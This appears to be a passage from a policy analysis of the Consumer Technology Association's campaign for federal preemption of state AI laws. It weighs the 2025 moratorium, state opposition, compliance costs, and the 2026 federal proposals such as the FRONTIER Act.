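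CTA probably took no visible part in the effort to put preemption in the defense bill. The Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) named Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as advocates of a preemptive federal standard, but not CTA. The association also does not appear to have published a letter or statement asking for the measure, though it had published several on preemption in the budget bill. It could have lobbied privately, and Meta and Google are both members.

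On December 11, Trump signed an executive order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported that a draft circulated in November included a task force "to challenge State AI laws". The signed order kept the task force, which sits in the Justice Department and sues states. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and withhold some BEAD money from states that have them, an approach also used in the Senate's June draft. It directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state rules on AI output. It told White House advisers to draft a bill preempting state AI laws, except those on child safety and state governments'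 own use of AI.

None of these steps suspends a state law, so companies subject to one on December 12 still had to obey it. A president cannot repeal a state law by order. A court has to strike it down, Congress or an agency with the legal power has to preempt it, or the state has to give way. Shapiro nevertheless welcomed the order in the Consumer Technology Association's *AI Regulation Must Happen at the Federal Level, CTA CEO Says* (2025), writing that it gave innovators "breathing room".

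### The argument at its strongest

CTA starts from the fact that AI products cross state lines. A company that sells one model nationwide cannot easily build a different version for each state. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), allied with CTA on this issue, argued that companies will fit their national product to the strictest rules, so people in states without AI laws will get restricted products too. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter that Shapiro signed, calls this a problem of democratic accountability because a few states set policy for people who cannot vote in those states.

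That argument is hard to reconcile with CTA's complaint about 50 different regimes, because if the strictest state sets the standard, a company has one set of rules to follow. The burden multiplies only where state laws conflict or each requires its own paperwork. Fabrizio testified that many bills had conflicting definitions, requirements and liability rules. But the more than 1,000 bills CTA cited in its May and June letters were bills introduced, and most bills fail. Shapiro said in December that states had considered more than 1,200 and passed just over 100.

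CTA's case is mainly about cost. Much of the work of compliance, such as reading a law, documenting a system and hiring a lawyer, costs about the same whatever a company's sales, so small companies spend a larger share of their revenue on it. In the table's invented example, ten states each have an AI law, and complying with one law costs $40,000 a year. Complying with all ten costs $400,000 if the laws have nothing in common, or $85,000 if they overlap so much that each law after the first adds only $5,000. Complying with a somewhat stricter national law costs $60,000.

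| Invented example | Share of revenue, company earning $2 million | Share of revenue, company earning $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated state laws | 20% | 0.02% |
| Ten overlapping state laws | 4.25% | 0.004% |
| One national law | 3% | 0.003% |

The example supports CTA's claim that the burden falls hardest on small companies, though it assumes that the laws apply to them at all. The savings from replacing state laws with one national law depend heavily on how much the state laws overlap. The small company saves 17 percent of its revenue in one case and 1.25 percent in the other. The moratorium would have saved even more than a national law because Congress had no AI statute ready to take effect, but the extra saving would have come from having fewer rules rather than uniform ones.

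The Entrepreneur Council rejected the charge that the moratorium was a gift to "Big Tech". Its leaders wrote that only the largest companies have the "armies of compliance lawyers" that 50 state regimes would require, so a patchwork of laws protects them from competition. This is a good reason for a start-up to want preemption, but it does not explain why Meta and Google also wanted it. Presumably they expected to gain more from lighter regulation than they would lose to new competitors.

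CTA cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as precedents. The tax act is more like the moratorium. It temporarily barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access and from taxing online commerce in discriminatory ways, but left ordinary sales taxes alone. CTA describes the moratorium in the same way, as a bar on singling out a young technology that still leaves it subject to general law. But the tax act dealt only with taxes, and its first term was three years. The 1996 act overrode state barriers to competition in telephone service but came with detailed federal rules, so it is a better precedent for the statute CTA requested in March than for a moratorium.

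CTA also argues that policy mistakes would do serious harm because other countries are competing. Shapiro and Fabrizio described a Chinese government with a unified strategy and heavy investment in chips and data centers, and in April CTA cited the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek as proof that the American lead was not secure. As a warning about regulation, Fabrizio pointed to reports of companies holding back features in Europe because of the EU's AI Act. These reports are evidence more against strict rules than against a patchwork of laws, since the AI Act is a single law for the whole European Union.

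Lastly, CTA responds to the concern that a moratorium would leave people unprotected. Shapiro told the Senate leaders that states could still act against deception, discrimination and safety risks "so long as they do so in technology-neutral ways". The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* lists civil rights law, product recall powers and court-made remedies among the general laws that states would keep. R Street, which received a grant from CTA in 2024, supported the compromise. The idea that such laws reach AI also has independent support. *Adam Thierer Testimony* quotes the Massachusetts attorney general, who stated in 2024 that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they would in any other context.

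The weak point in CTA's case is the drafting of the House moratorium. Shapiro described a moratorium that clearly spared technology-neutral laws, but the House text left the courts to decide whether it did. A clearer exemption could have fixed this without giving up the rest of the argument, but CTA did not ask for one in its letters.

### Where other trade groups stood

CTA's position was common in its industry. IAPP reported that when the White House collected comments for the AI Action Plan in March 2025, several companies and trade groups asked for federal legislation ahead of a patchwork of state laws. ITI also wanted a national standard, according to MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'*.

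The US Chamber of Commerce's position on the moratorium was the closest to CTA's. On June 9, 2025, it and a long list of state and local chambers wrote to the same two Senate leaders in support of the full ten years. CTA did not sign that letter and sent its own two weeks later. Both groups emphasized the 1,000 bills and the burden on small business. The Chamber also cited a survey in which 25 percent of small business owners were avoiding AI tools over "legal or compliance issues", though that figure does not separate state AI laws from other legal worries.

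The Chamber wanted time for Congress to adopt tailored rules "as necessary", which left open the possibility that it would adopt none. But CTA said a national framework should follow, and had published one. CTA's position is in principle a larger concession to regulation, but it proposed no deadline for Congress and no consequence if the ten years passed without a law.

In January 2026 CTA signed the letter organized by Americans for Prosperity, along with CCIA, NetChoice and dozens of mostly conservative and free-market groups. The Chamber, ITI, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) did not sign. That is weak evidence of disagreement, since a trade group may decline to sign a letter because of its wording or its other signatories. ITI and the Chamber had also already endorsed preemption elsewhere.

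CTA stood out mainly for its persistence and its choice of messengers. It put start-up founders' names on its letter to the House, and it asked Congress for the same ten-year preemption of state AI laws eleven weeks after the Senate had rejected it almost unanimously. The January letter was more modest. Its signers asked Congress to preempt "certain" state laws for an unspecified "limited period."

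## The case against, and where the two sides disagree

Many of the moratorium's opponents were state officials from both parties. They disagreed with CTA about what states could still enforce, how much state AI law there was, which companies would benefit from overriding it, and whether Congress would write a replacement.

### The opponents' case

On May 16, 2025, a bipartisan coalition of 40 attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing the House text (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition Urging Congress to Oppose Efforts*, 2025). In June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states sent their own letter opposing it (MacKenzie, *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*). When House Republicans tried to revive preemption that November, 36 attorneys general objected again (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition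 of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025).

The attorneys general objected mainly that the House bill would suspend state laws but, in a passage quoted by StateScoop, "does not propose any regulatory scheme to replace or supplement" them. They had an institutional interest in the outcome, since the moratorium would have taken away some of their enforcement powers. But partisanship does not explain the letter, because the Republicans among them were opposing their own party's bill.

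State legislators had a similar interest. Tabin (2025), who represents the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) in Washington, told a Vermont committee that NCSL's opposition rested on a resolution its members approved unanimously. NCSL argued that AI's effects on privacy, fraud, jobs and schools keep changing, so legislators need freedom to respond. Its president, a leader of Utah's Senate, renewed the objection on June 24 (NCSL, 2025).

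A day earlier, California's privacy agency and the attorneys general of six states had written to Thune and Schumer, the Senate leaders to whom Shapiro sent CTA's letter. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), they listed 17 state privacy laws that let people opt out of automated processing used in decisions with significant legal effects, and warned that the moratorium threatened those rights. They also noted that federal laws on medical and financial privacy let states add stronger protections, and said that Congress rarely overrides state law without passing a federal law on the same subject.

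The advocacy group Demand Progress and more than 100 consumer, civil rights, labor and other organizations criticized the moratorium more broadly in *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). They called it a "total immunity provision" under which even a company that deliberately designed a harmful algorithm would be unaccountable. This overstates the effect, because federal law would still have applied, and so would general state law if courts honored the moratorium's exemption for it. They argued more carefully that regulators often cannot enforce general laws against an AI system unless other rules make the system transparent.

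In 2024, CTA gave grants to the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of the signers, and to NCSL's foundation, but both the center and NCSL opposed the moratorium.

### What states would have kept

Shapiro had assured the Senate that states could keep using technology-neutral laws. Haykel (2025) wrote *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium. Haykel examined 16 state laws and judged that the moratorium would likely void six, possibly void eight and probably spare two. The laws were case studies from five policy areas, so these proportions do not apply to state AI laws in general.

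The six laws in most danger all single out AI. They cover hiring and video interviews in Illinois, disclosure to consumers in Utah, high-risk systems in Colorado, and labels and training data in California. Most of the laws in the middle group deal with privacy, social media feeds or synthetic media. Haykel noted that a court might spare laws that regulate AI only incidentally, but thought that doing so would conflict with the text's plain meaning.

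Haykel's reading helps CTA on ordinary fraud and civil rights statutes. Haykel opposed the moratorium but still treated generally applicable laws as exempt in their own right, despite the loose drafting of the House exemption, so a court might well have done the same.

The harder cases are laws that apply a general principle specifically to AI, such as Illinois HB 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act in 2024. If an employer ranks job applicants with software sold nationwide, and the software's score influences a human decision, the software is an automated decision system under the House definition. HB 3773 restricts how the employer may use it, which counts as regulating it. The exemption for criminal penalties would not apply because HB 3773 is a civil rights law, and the exemption for laws that speed AI adoption would not apply because its purpose is to prevent discrimination.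 The provisions are also not technology-neutral, since the duties arise only when an employer uses AI.

| Provision of HB 3773 | Under the House moratorium | What Illinois could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Employers may not use AI that causes discrimination | Probably unenforceable | The Human Rights Act's general ban on job discrimination |
| Employers may not use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups | Probably unenforceable | The same general ban, without the specific rule on zip codes |
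| Employers must tell employees when they use AI in these decisions | Probably unenforceable | No close equivalent |

Illinois could have argued that HB 3773 merely updates a general statute and that a court should judge the statute as a whole. Haykel raised this argument for a Tennessee law on imitating people's voices and expected litigation over it, with no clear winner.

CTA's claim therefore holds for the ban on discrimination but not for the duty to give notice. A rejected applicant could still bring a complaint, but might not know that software had influenced the decision. CTA could reply that investigators can demand this information once someone complains, and that Illinois could require employers to disclose every scoring method they use, including paper tests. A neutral rule like that would have had a better chance of surviving, but it would have required a new law in Illinois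 and similar laws in every other state that wanted to keep its protections.

The Senate version was harsher in one respect because it dropped the exemption for criminal penalties, as Alvarez (2025) points out in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the Center for American Progress. Alvarez gives the example of a Utah law that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

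Opponents disagreed about how far the moratorium would reach into state government. Alvarez argued that it would unconstitutionally stop legislatures from setting rules for how their own courts use AI. Haykel, however, thought California and New Hampshire laws on state agencies' use of AI would probably survive, because those laws do not appear to regulate AI in interstate commerce.

### How large the patchwork is

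CTA's figures for state AI legislation are mostly counts of bills. The table lists them alongside figures from NCSL and CCIA, another technology trade group that favors preemption.

| Source | Period | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTA | To early March 2025 | 781 | Not given |
| NCSL | To mid-May 2025 | About 550 | Not given |
| CTA | To May 2025 | More than 1,000 | Not given |
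| CCIA | 2025, published in November | 1,134 | 131 |
| Shapiro | To December 2025 | More than 1,200 | Just over 100 |

In May 2025, CTA counted nearly twice as many AI bills as NCSL (2025). The most likely reason is that they define an AI bill differently, since many bills mention AI only in passing. The counts of enacted laws are closer. About 12 percent of the bills became law, according to CCIA figures reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

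Even the enacted total overstates the number of laws AI developers must comply with. A 2026 Virginia law, for example, requires a state commission to study independent audits of AI and imposes no duty on any company. Of the 16 laws in Haykel's sample, only three are described as placing duties directly on companies that develop or provide AI systems. The rest apply to employers, social media platforms, political advertisers, state agencies and others. CTA's argument depends most on the number of laws that bind developers, but neither CTA nor its opponents appear to have published that count.

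The state laws on frontier models do bind developers, so comparing them is a small test of whether such laws conflict. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and they share most of their definitions. But developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in the other two states, and only Illinois requires independent audits. A company can satisfy all three by reporting within 72 hours and hiring an auditor. That costs more than complying with California's law alone, but much less than complying with three unrelated laws.

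State privacy authorities made the same point about privacy laws, which they described as "remarkably consistent" across states. They called patchwork concerns "overstated" because states copy and coordinate with one another. CTA can fairly answer that privacy laws had years to converge and that AI laws cover a wider range of subjects. The number of AI laws is also still growing. Nearly every state with an active session in 2026 considered AI legislation, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026). Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, after CCIA asked for a veto.

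Neither side has measured the cost of complying with differing state AI laws. CCIA estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it covers the federal budget rather than companies' legal bills. Jones wrote that inconsistent laws "can increase compliance costs" but gave no amount.

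A useful measurement would compare what similar companies spend under one state's law with what they spend under several. Without that comparison, CTA has good reason to say that differing laws add costs, but not that the costs are large enough to justify suspending all of those laws.

### Who would gain

CTA presented preemption as a benefit mainly to small companies, and its opponents partly agreed. Haykel conceded that preemption would spare start-ups and other small businesses high compliance costs. Alvarez wrote that smaller firms' concerns "may not be baseless" but that large technology companies would gain at least as much from preemption.

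These claims are about different measures of savings. Small companies would probably save a larger share of their revenue, as CTA argued. But large companies sell more products in more states and are subject to some laws that exempt small ones, so they could save much more in dollars. Large companies might also value being able to release products sooner, a benefit that would not appear in a compliance budget.

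How much preemption would help small companies also depends on which laws Congress overrides. State frontier AI laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with large revenues, so overriding them would save an ordinary start-up almost nothing. A hiring law such as Illinois's can affect a small employer that buys screening software. California's training data law covers generative AI developers more generally, and a start-up could well find it burdensome. The moratorium would have suspended all of these laws, so it would have helped large companies a great deal and small ones to a lesser extent.

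Most of CTA's members are small, but that does not show how much each pays in dues, who directs the lobbying or whose preferences prevail when members disagree. Meta and Google's membership does not prove that they wrote CTA's position, either.

There is little evidence from small companies, and neither side appears to have surveyed AI start-ups about the moratorium. The US Chamber of Commerce's survey of small business owners covered legal worries in general. The leaders of CTA's Entrepreneur Council publicly supported CTA, and Alvarez acknowledged that some smaller AI firms had signed letters to the White House complaining about differing state laws. The opponents' May letter had few business signers, among them Mozilla and the American Sustainable Business Council, and no obvious group of AI start-ups. Start-ups' public statements therefore favor CTA, though founders who volunteer for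 a trade group's campaign are not a representative sample.

### Whether Congress would fill the gap

CTA called the moratorium a pause that would give Congress time to write a national law. Its precedent, the Internet Tax Freedom Act, is a poor guide to whether Congress would do so. Alvarez notes that the moratorium reached beyond a single activity such as taxation into employment, health care, housing and elections. States that could not tax internet access could still protect internet users in other ways. Congress repeatedly extended the tax ban and made it permanent in 2016, which shows that a temporary ban on state action can last. That did little harm when the purpose was simply to prevent a tax, but a lasting ban on AI laws would leave people without the protections those laws provide.

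Alvarez argued that conflict among states often moves Congress to act, citing the contradictory court decisions that preceded the 1996 law on online platforms' liability. On this view, a moratorium would remove the pressure for a federal law. CTA's best answer is that nearly 20 states have passed comprehensive privacy laws since 2018, and Congress still has not. Alvarez blamed industry, saying companies opposed the federal bills that would have unified the rules. CTA did want a federal privacy law, but one that states could not strengthen.

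In January 2026, CTA again asked Congress to "enshrine the national framework", in a statement to a House subcommittee chaired by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican (Consumer Technology Association). On March 20, the White House published its proposals for a national law. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the proposals would bar states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers for what others do with their models. States would keep general laws protecting children.

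CTA welcomed the proposals the same day in *One Nation, One Rulebook, CTA Lauds Administration's National AI Framework* (2026). It agreed that children need special protection and that harmful deepfakes should be regulated, though it had offered no exemptions for either subject in 2025. CTA did not say whether states or only Congress should make those rules.

On June 4, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to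 $1 million a day.

In *CTA Welcomes Dedicated Bipartisan Collaboration on AI Policy* (2026), CTA's Fabrizio praised the sponsors' cooperation and said the draft "helps advance the conversation", but she did not endorse it or comment on the audits or the three-year limit. NetChoice also supported the effort in general but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime".

The draft did not satisfy the opponents of 2025 either. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress to Reject the Great American Artificial* (2026) reported that more than 130 organizations had asked Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it". Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would preempt state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum thought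 the line between AI development and use would be hard to draw. For example, a state law on chatbots might survive if it governs how companies offer them to the public, but not if it requires changes to a model's training.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The table compares it with the earlier proposals, using the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

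| | Moratorium, May 2025 | Discussion draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | Those regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Those specifically regulating model development | New duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| Duration | Ten years | Three years | No end date |
| Federal duties in return | None | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports | Similar, plus emergency powers to restrict a model |
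| Illinois HB 3773 | Probably blocked | Probably kept | Probably kept |

The FRONTIER Act expressly preserves generally applicable laws, rules on the use of AI and laws protecting minors. These exemptions cover much of what Shapiro had said the moratorium would leave to the states. ARI welcomed some of the changes but objected that preemption would start immediately and never expire, while the market for outside auditors would take years to develop (Americans for Responsible Innovation). CTA does not appear to have commented publicly on the bill.

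On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revision that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. This change would meet the opponents' main demand, but companies would still have to follow stricter state laws, which CTA has been trying to prevent. The bill was still before House committees in the autumn, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January, when Democrats take control of the House.

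Seventeen months after the Senate vote, Congress had not passed a national AI framework. Had the moratorium become law, states could not have enforced many of their AI laws during that time, and there would have been no federal replacement. Congress might have acted differently if state laws had already been suspended, but probably not faster. The 2026 proposals offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption, and industry would have had less reason to accept that trade if it had already won the moratorium.
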